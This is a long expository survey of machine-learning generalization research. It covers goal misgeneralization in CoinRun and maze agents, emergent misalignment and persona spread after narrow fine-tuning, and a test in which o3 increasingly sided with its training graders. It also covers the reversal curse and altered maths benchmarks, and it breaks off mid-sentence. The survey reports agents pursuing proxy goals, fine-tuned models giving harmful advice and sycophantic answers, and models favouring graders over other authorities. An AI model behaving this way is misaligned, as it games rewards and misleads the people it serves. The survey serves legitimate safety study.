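In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of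 the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored coins. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it had partly learned to seek the coin.

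Langosco and colleagues then found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and that using more of these levels reduced it further. The agent needed more variation in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agent still used location as a guide, and it stopped only when the region was quite large.

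*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to training on average reward. If the coin is elsewhere in one level out of 100, an agent that always goes right loses at most 1% of the average, and imperfect training may never correct it. The alternative is to minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward on a level $\ell$ and the reward the agent's policy $\pi$ can expect there:

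$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\ell}\ \big[V^{*}(\ell) - V^{\pi}(\ell)\big]$$

The agent that always goes right has a large regret on the rare level, so it cannot be the minimax solution. Worst-group training on Waterbirds uses the same idea. The paper shows that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on varied levels, but they did not always find the minimax solution.

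An unintended goal can also be one that was a useful step towards the intended goal in training. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, though half of the keys were useless.

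### Following the wrong guide

Replacing another agent in the environment can have the same effect as moving the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert around the obstacles and repeatedly collected negative rewards. It could observe these rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore.

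When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck but scored better, because doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1. Shah and colleagues therefore regard goal misgeneralization as more dangerous than a loss of capability, since an agent that remains capable can do more damage.

### Color, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues had also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases where it had a free choice, which looks like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, complicated this interpretation by showing that the software, which shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of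 the time. They built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colors, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes of computing, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

The agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. In the first 100 runs, which differed only in the random seed, most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose the line and others chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the line had learned to look at the green channel, and that those that chose the gem had learned to look at the red channel, where a green line hardly shows.

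To test this, they trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines helped predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$). So part of the apparent preference for color over shape was an arbitrary choice of color channel, which depended on the random seed, as BERT's scores on HANS did.

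Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Whether these are goals

"The agent wants to go right" says more than anyone observed. Langosco and colleagues tried to give the word "goal" a testable meaning by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Under one, the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$. Under the other, it is a mere device $d$ that follows a fixed rule:

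$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. A path counts as goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and the agent explanation fits it better than the device explanation. In a small grid world, one agent walked to the goal's old location. The negative log-probabilities of its path, where lower means a better fit, were 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. For an agent that got stuck, they were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fit slightly better. Langosco and colleagues admit that sensible weights are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in large environments.

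Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits the behavior. They imagine a mouse in a maze where every path ends in a black hole. Wandering at random is then an optimal way to reach it, so whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the experimenter sets up the model. It is also hard to tell from behavior whether an agent has a certain goal or a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match or winning it by a certain margin.

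The CoinRun agent raises the same difficulty, because "go right" and "go to the wall" predict the same behavior in ordinary levels. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall in all 114 trials where it reached it. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so it isn't clear which proxy would be "the agent's goal".

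Shah and colleagues avoid some of this by defining a goal as a task that the model's behavior performs well, whether or not the model represents it internally. The drawback is that even very simple behavior can count as pursuing a goal. They gave a language model ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before calculating. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering, but this could equally be called a habit.

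The experimental results stand, but the objection is a reason not to treat them as evidence of a lasting aim inside the network. Examining the network's internals may help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behavior becomes weaker evidence about a system's goals as the system grows more capable, because behaving well can also serve an unintended objective. It therefore combines behavioral tests with evidence from a model's internal representations.

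Better-controlled behavioral tests help too. A test on OpenAI's alignment blog measures whether a language model sides with the grader that scores it in training or with another authority. Researchers train one copy of a model on invented documents that describe graders as rewarding one coding style, $f$, and a law as requiring the opposite. A second copy gets documents with the two preferences exchanged. The measure is

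$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when graders prefer it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the law prefers it}$$

If the two rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. An existing habit of using $f$ raises both rates, so it has little effect on the gap. In saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, the gap grew in the grader's favor as reinforcement learning went on.

### Narrow training, broad effects

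Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples can change its behavior far outside that set, whereas what the CoinRun agent learned about coins did not extend far enough. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws. According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o produced insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

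The training data need not be harmful. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 factually defensible answers about subjects such as economics, musical taste and workplace policy. Some sets leaned politically left and others right. To measure breadth, they asked the models about subjects absent from training, and another language model scored each answer's political position from 0 to 1. For a question $p$ and a dimension $k$, such as social values, the shift is the change in the average score:

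$$\Delta_k(p) = \bar s_k(p, \text{fine-tuned}) - \bar s_k(p, \text{original})$$

Training on right-leaning economics answers shifted the average score 0.186 to the right, and training on left-leaning ones shifted it 0.168 to the left. Answers also shifted on criminal justice, the environment and vacation planning, but barely changed on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Scores from three other language models agreed closely, and a multiple-choice version that needed no scorer showed the same pattern. The shifts were smaller in another model, Gemma-3, at 0.04 and 0.09.

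Graham and colleagues also trained the model on answers meant to be balanced, and it still moved to the right of where it started. Comparing the right-leaning model only with the original would therefore overstate the effect of the slant in its training answers.

### The persona explanation

One explanation is that a model learns a character along with the answers. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI notes that language models learn patterns of behavior from text and can act like different types of people, or "personas". Fine-tuning on bad answers in one area might strengthen a careless or malicious persona, which then shows up in other areas. OpenAI reports finding a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model that controls this effect.

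One result from Graham and colleagues fits this explanation less well. When asked which way to turn at a fork, models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right" more often, and those trained on left-leaning economics chose "left" more often. A political character would not obviously affect this choice, so part of the spread may come from associations between words.

OpenAI's models developed an unplanned habit of mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, because a reward used to train it had accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. The habit then spread to other styles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed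 the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 never had the personality but showed another increase, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. The habit therefore spread in two ways, by carrying over between personas and through later training on text that already contained it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, used the persona idea to predict how far a habit will spread. They propose that a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when the prompt doesn't specify another, influences behavior in every context. Training a habit in a context close to the default should change this shared persona and so spread the habit widely, while a habit trained in a distant context, such as playing an unusual character, should stay in that context.

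They fine-tuned two models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins and giving shorter reasoning, each under 15 different system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question), which produced 120 fine-tuned models. They defined a habit's narrowness as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Before training, they measured each prompt's distance from the default prompt by comparing the model's average internal activations under the two prompts on 10,000 web texts. Habits trained under more distant prompts tended to be narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

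Interventions supported the link. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond under a character prompt as it would by default, habits it later learned under that prompt spread more widely in all nine conditions they tried. But the distance measures how differently a model processes text under two prompts, and that processing could differ in ways other than persona. They present the distance as a guide to which of several contexts will give a narrower result, not as an estimate of how far a given habit will spread.

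### Prior activations and ordinary data

Activations also carry some information about which questions narrow fine-tuning will affect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on each test question before narrow fine-tuning. They reduced the activations to 150 numbers and fitted a simple formula to the harmlessness scores of the answers after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fit, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in the scores. Fitting it requires scores from a model that has already been fine-tuned, so the method can't yet forecast the effects beforehand. Different training sets also left the same model with different patterns of damage, so the starting model alone doesn't determine the outcome.

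Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment generally rose as the training loss fell. They varied the learning rate schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less misalignment, but found no meaningful improvement.

Mixing in ordinary data helps only partly. Graham and colleagues added one general assistant example for each economics example. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten categories tested, while the right-leaning model still differed in two. Zhao and colleagues mixed in the model's own earlier responses under the default prompt. In another version, they added a penalty for departing from those responses. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

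| Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin examples only | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| With earlier responses mixed in | 62.7% | 4.0% |

### Two forecasts from autumn 2026

In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to forecast side effects before any fine-tuning. They took 66 values, such as honesty, from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one at a time, using two training methods. Then they tested every resulting model on all 66 values, in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict. If a model follows a value in a share $a$ of cases before training and $a'$ after, the effect is

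$$G = \frac{a'-a}{1-a}\ \text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a'-a}{a}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 100%, and a fall from 60% to 30% counts as −0.5. The results form a 49-by-66 table of effects for each model and method.

The forecast uses only the untrained model. For each value, the researchers collected responses that support it and responses that oppose it, then took the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. They used this difference as the value's direction and predicted that training on one value would promote others with similar directions. The best activation-based methods reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects, compared with 0.05 for comparing written descriptions of the values. Training on one value therefore does not necessarily promote another that sounds similar.

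A rank correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. One reason for error is that similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. But Liu and colleagues calculated that a perfect symmetric forecast would reach 0.89, so symmetry explains only a small part of the shortfall.

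In November, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reported much closer predictions of a more limited kind. They fine-tuned five models on answers from one domain, such as medicine, that showed one of two traits, unsafe advice or excessive agreement with the user (sycophancy). Then they measured how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. After the same bell-curve rescaling that gave straight lines for image classifiers, the two rates again lay close to a line:

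$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

For example, if $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a trait that appears in 50% of answers in the training domain would appear in about 16% elsewhere, and one that appears in 90% would appear in about 41%. When the researchers fitted all five models together, $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison. In a stricter test, they fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, and the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had a slope of 0.16 between advice on extreme sports and medical advice, while the others had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66.

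Common ways of restraining training, such as weight decay, mostly moved a model along its line, so the trait spread less only because the model had learned less of it. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of domains, but not for sycophancy, and the researchers do not know why. A line fitted to models with all layers trained can therefore be wrong for a model with only some layers trained.

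Using the line also requires more information than Liu and colleagues' method. A developer has to fine-tune the new model, measure the trait in the training domain, and already have results from other models for the same pair of domains. The line can save the developer from testing every domain, but it cannot reveal a trait nobody measured. Graham and colleagues suggest previewing the shift without fine-tuning, by putting five training examples in the original model's prompt. On economics questions, this reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused. On other subjects, it tended to show the direction of the shift but missed much of its size, and fine-tuning sometimes caused a substantial shift where the preview showed none.

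### When training and test prompts differ

Each of these measurements depends on the test prompt. The model trained with the penalty learned the habit as well as the other models did, but showed it mostly under the training prompt. A researcher who looked only at the last column of the goblin table might therefore conclude that it had learned almost nothing. Conversely, a test that reuses the training prompt will overstate how far a habit has spread.

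The problem is worst when the method under study changes the prompt. In inoculation prompting, engineers add an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted trait, then remove it before the model is used. They hope the model will associate the trait with the instruction, so that its general behavior changes less. If the trait is rarer afterwards, the method may have worked as intended, or the model may have tied everything it learned to the training prompt, which is now missing. In the second case, wanted traits should become rarer too.

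One useful control replaces the instruction with a fixed, irrelevant sentence during training. In some experiments this has also suppressed traits, even though an irrelevant sentence cannot inoculate against anything. Another check rewords the instruction in thousands of ways so that the model cannot rely on one wording. This often restores the wanted trait but tends to bring back some of the unwanted one. In those cases, at least part of the apparent benefit came from the mismatch between the training and test prompts.

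Researchers can reduce the confusion by testing every model under its training prompt as well as under new ones. This is easy when the context is a fixed sentence. Zhao and colleagues note that a context can also build up over several turns of conversation or come from a document, which makes it much harder to tell which test prompts differ from training.

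## Facts recalled in one direction only, 2023 to 2026

The prompt can affect which facts a fine-tuned model appears to have learned, as well as which habits. A language model that has learned from its training text that Alice's husband is Bob may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot recall A when given B.

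### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities to ensure that the facts were not in any model's pretraining data. For 30 of them, every training sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked it about every fact in both directions, using new wordings.

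| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. A model that scores zero could still have partial knowledge, so the researchers also measured the probability the model assigned to the right name after the description. It was no higher than the probability of a random name from the same dataset. Larger models, other training settings and more data did not help. Training on a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help either, although it could have taught the model that such facts are reversible. The same models can reverse a fact when the statement is in the prompt.

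Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child of each of these parents, it answered correctly for only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text, and fine-tuning may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people. But Llama-1 models without such fine-tuning showed the same gap.

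People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in people as stark as a score of zero.

### One fact, two weights

The usual explanation starts from what next-word training asks of a model. Take a toy model with one weight $w(x \to y)$ for every ordered pair of names, which says how strongly the name $x$ in the text supports $y$ as the answer:

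$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{w(x\to y)}}{\sum_z e^{w(x\to z)}}$$

Suppose there are 100 names and all weights start at zero, so every answer has a probability of 1%. The model trains on "Alice's husband is Bob". The loss is $-\log p(\text{Bob} \mid \text{Alice})$, which depends only on the weights that start from Alice. With a learning rate of 1, the first step raises $w(\text{Alice}\to\text{Bob})$ by 0.99 and lowers the other 99 weights from Alice by 0.01 each. The weights that start from Bob have a gradient of zero throughout training.

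| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from Alice to Bob | 0 | 9.1 |
| Probability of "Bob" given Alice | 1% | 99% |
| Weight from Bob to Alice | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "Alice" given Bob | 1% | 1% |

Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simplified one-layer transformer recalls facts in one direction only. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above that of a random guess. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result.

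Facts in a large network share weights, so an update that helps the model recall a fact in one direction could in principle help in the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B as well would make sense, but the gradient depends only on predicting B from A, not on whether the model will later have to predict A from B.

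### Stored but out of reach

Models can fail even on questions asked in the forward direction. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses this design and also draws the place of work independently, so that no fact follows from the others and a right answer has to come from memory rather than reasoning.

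When each person had a single biography, with its sentences in a fixed order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. Most of its correct answers were about birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and it got 33% of those questions right. When each person had five biographies with different wordings and shuffled sentences, it answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

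Allen-Zhu and Li found out why by fitting simple classifiers to the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time before reaching the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned that someone born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works at Meta. A question that gives only the name lacks those other details. With five shuffled biographies per person, classifiers could identify all six facts almost as soon as the name had appeared.

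Varied wording did not help with reversal. In a companion paper on knowledge manipulation (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), models had to name a person from biographical details. Accuracy was near zero even when the question gave every detail and asked only for a first name. It improved only when the training biographies put some of the details before the name. In both failures, the model could retrieve a fact only from whatever had preceded it in training.

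### Word order or meaning

A model that cannot get from "A is the father of B" to B's father might lack the idea that "father" and "son" are inverses, or it might simply depend on word order. Most tests of reversal change both at once. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated them with invented families. After training on "A is the father of B", they could ask two kinds of question:

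- "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation, but still goes from A to B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence, but goes from B to A.

With suitable training, small models got over 95% of the first kind right, but at most about 50% of the second. Symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn, showed a similar gap between the two orders. The gap nearly disappeared when the training text gave people's jobs in both orders.

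This is good evidence against the explanation that these models failed because they had not learned what the relation means. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to left-to-right decoding, which goes a little further than their results support. The model that learned jobs in both orders also generates text from left to right, but it had no gap, so the order of the training text seems to matter more than the order in which the model generates text. Zhu and colleagues did not test for the gap in pretrained models, and they covered only a few kinds of relation.

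If the order of the training text is the problem, a possible remedy is to train on both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train a model on every text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases kept intact. They report that it does far better on reversal tasks than a standard model given the same training compute. They argue that more web text would not be enough by itself, because most facts appear rarely and may never occur in both orders.

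### Models that fill in blanks

Other researchers changed the training task. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, trained to predict the next word, scored 0%. Masked diffusion models extend this approach. They learn to reconstruct randomly hidden words from the text on both sides, and they write by filling in a series of blanks over several steps.

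Hiding words during training makes A a target as well as B, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this does not fully explain why such models escape the reversal curse. Hiding "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob" can train the model to recover Alice when Bob is to the right of the blank. In "Bob's wife is ___", Bob is to the left of the blank, an arrangement the model has not seen in training for this pair.

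They fill the gap with a one-layer model. When Bob is at position $j$ and the blank at position $i$, Bob adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$$

to the score for "Alice". The weight $Y$ says how strongly Bob supports Alice as the answer, and $\alpha$ is the attention that the blank pays to Bob. With encodings that represent relative distance, such as RoPE and ALiBi, position affects only $\alpha$. So filling in a blank before Bob strengthens the same $Y$ that the model needs for a blank after Bob.

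To test this, researchers trained one-layer models on pairs such as d and D, always with the small letter first, and then asked for the small letter when the capital came first. In sequences of ten tokens, a next-word model scored 0%, and a masked model with RoPE scored 43.1%. When they changed only the position encoding, the masked model scored 99.8% with ALiBi, which keeps attention more alike in the two arrangements, and 11.5% with learned absolute positions, where the stored evidence depends on position. This is stronger support than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the failure changed with it.

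The proofs cover only one layer. In LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights, training on one order made the correct reverse answer more probable, but it stayed less probable than the forward answer. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the internal state LLaDA uses to look up a fact depends on the direction of the question. The methods they describe for editing a stored fact from one side do not change reverse answers. Their own method edits the fact from both sides, and it raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream, another diffusion model.

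### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary next-word training and added sentences that carry no new information. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples, using three kinds of training item:

1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
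2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then completed "The wife of Bob is" correctly about half the time, up from almost never after training on the forward facts alone. The proposed explanation is that items 1 and 3 give "Alice's husband" and "Bob" the same name, so the model comes to treat them alike and can apply what it learned about the wife of Alice's husband to the wife of Bob.

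The wording of the bridge matters a great deal. When the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced item 2, the model never learned to reverse the facts. A competing shortcut is to copy the name in the question, which gives "The wife of Bob is Bob". Accuracy also fell with longer names, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to about 10% when names took three tokens. It varied from 12% to 55% with the strength of weight decay.

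Ma and colleagues present this as the first method to break the reversal curse in next-word models without reversing the training data or changing the training method. The claim is fair, because no training sentence goes from the word "Bob" to Alice. But item 2 makes Alice the answer to a question about her husband's wife, so the successful recipe still trains the model to produce A.

### One entry or two

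A person who learns that A is married to B seems to learn one fact that answers both "Who is A married to?" and "Who is B married to?" Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked whether the remedies give models anything similar. They trained some models to fill in blanks and others to predict the next word in text where each full sentence followed a copy of itself with some words hidden. In both cases, most facts appeared in both directions and the test facts in only one. They then repeated the training without ever hiding A.

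| Reversal accuracy | Filling in blanks | Next word, after a copy with blanks | When A was never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(The two methods used different pretrained models on the last two datasets, so the scores do not show which method is better.)

The last column fits the toy model, where the weight from Bob to Alice changes only if Alice is sometimes the target. Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the networks' activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. If a network stored both directions as a single fact, the activations should be close together, or at least differ in a consistent way. After next-word training with masked copies, a linear classifier could not distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reverse from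 the change between a fact and an unrelated one. The researchers conclude that the remedies add a second entry for the reverse direction, but acknowledge that a linear test would miss a more complicated link between the entries.

Two entries are compatible with the theory of Jeon and colleagues, although their explanation relies on shared storage. Their model shares one weight between two positions of Bob and uses it in both cases to predict Alice from Bob. Predicting Bob from Alice uses a different weight, $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$. Masked training strengthens both weights because it sometimes hides one name and sometimes the other.

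In Ma and colleagues' one-layer analysis of the identity bridge, forward and reverse facts also occupy separate blocks of the weight matrix. Training on forward facts alone leaves the reverse block without the right answer. With the bridge, gradient descent tends toward a simpler overall solution that fills in the reverse block too. The model still has two entries, but it infers the second from other sentences. This is closer to generalization than training on the reversed facts, though only about half of the inferred entries were right in the language model.

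*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) looks for the cause in how transformers represent concepts and reports a new architecture that overcomes the curse. Experiments with existing transformers have not yet shown that they store a fact as a single entry that can be recalled in either direction.

### Statements with no valid reverse

Many statements that fit the schema "A is B" cannot be reversed. If Alice is a doctor, it does not follow that any doctor is Alice, and Alice can trust Bob without Bob trusting her. A model that reversed every statement would therefore make different mistakes. The one-layer masked model could easily make mistakes of this kind, because learning to recover Alice in "___ trusts Bob" strengthens the weight that would suggest Alice in "Bob trusts ___". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns which relations have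 an inverse, or when it will reverse too much.

The objection does little to weaken the main experiments. Berglund and colleagues wrote each description to fit one person. In the biographies, 100,000 people share 67,200 possible birth dates, so a date often fits several people. But that cannot explain near-zero accuracy when the question gives all of a person's details. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that a sentence and its reverse can differ in emphasis, so they expect the two representations to be more closely linked than those of unrelated facts, but not identical.

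### Combining two stored facts

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail at a question that needs both. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 majors a "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject. The model could name people's majors with about 98% accuracy. After fine-tuning on comparisons among 50,000 people, it got 53.9% right on other people, compared with 50.5% for always giving the more common answer. It got 99.6% right when it wrote down the two majors first. Even after practice with these written steps, it got only 55.0% right when answering without them.

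Models are much better at using facts that are in the text they are reading, so it helps a model to write a fact down before using it. This helps less with reversal, because to write "Alice's husband is Bob" in answer to a question about Bob, the model must already have recalled Alice. Sometimes there is a way around this. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. For sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, which have no numbers, it recalled the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

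Those scores are from 2023, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. More recent work suggests that training data can let models combine facts without written steps. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which identity-bridge sentences let a model chain two facts after it had trained only on single facts. Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could infer "A is the grandfather of C" from "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C", with new names and both facts in the prompt. A small model trained on 50,000 invented families scored near 0%, and one trained on 100,000 scored 47.6%. Since the prompt supplied both facts, the model didn't have to recall them, but it did have to learn the rule for combining them, which took far more examples than learning that "father" and "son" are inverses.

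## Altered benchmarks, catalogues of errors and the comparison with people, 2023 to 2026

GPT-4's recall of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how much text a large language model can store. That text may include published test questions, so a right answer to a well-known question could come from memory. To check, researchers take familiar problems, change details that should not affect how to solve them, and see whether the model's score falls. A child who can work out how many apples are left when Tom eats 3 of 12 can also do it when Anna eats 4 of 15.

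A lower score on an altered problem doesn't prove that the model had memorized the original. The altered version may be harder or less clear, or the difference may be due to chance.

### School mathematics with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with extra steps. In one problem, a phone call costs less per minute after the first 10 minutes, and its harder version adds a second price cut and a discount on large bills. Another version adds a clause that is irrelevant to the answer.

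They tested 25 models, including o1-mini and o1-preview, the first models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
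| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally. They also wrote that they would not expect such variation from a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they did not test schoolchildren.

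The drops in the third column are small for the stronger models. With 100 problems, chance alone typically moves a score of 90% by about three points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the score on the original problems as exact, which made most of the drops statistically significant. They concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant under their critics' preferred assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, they fitted

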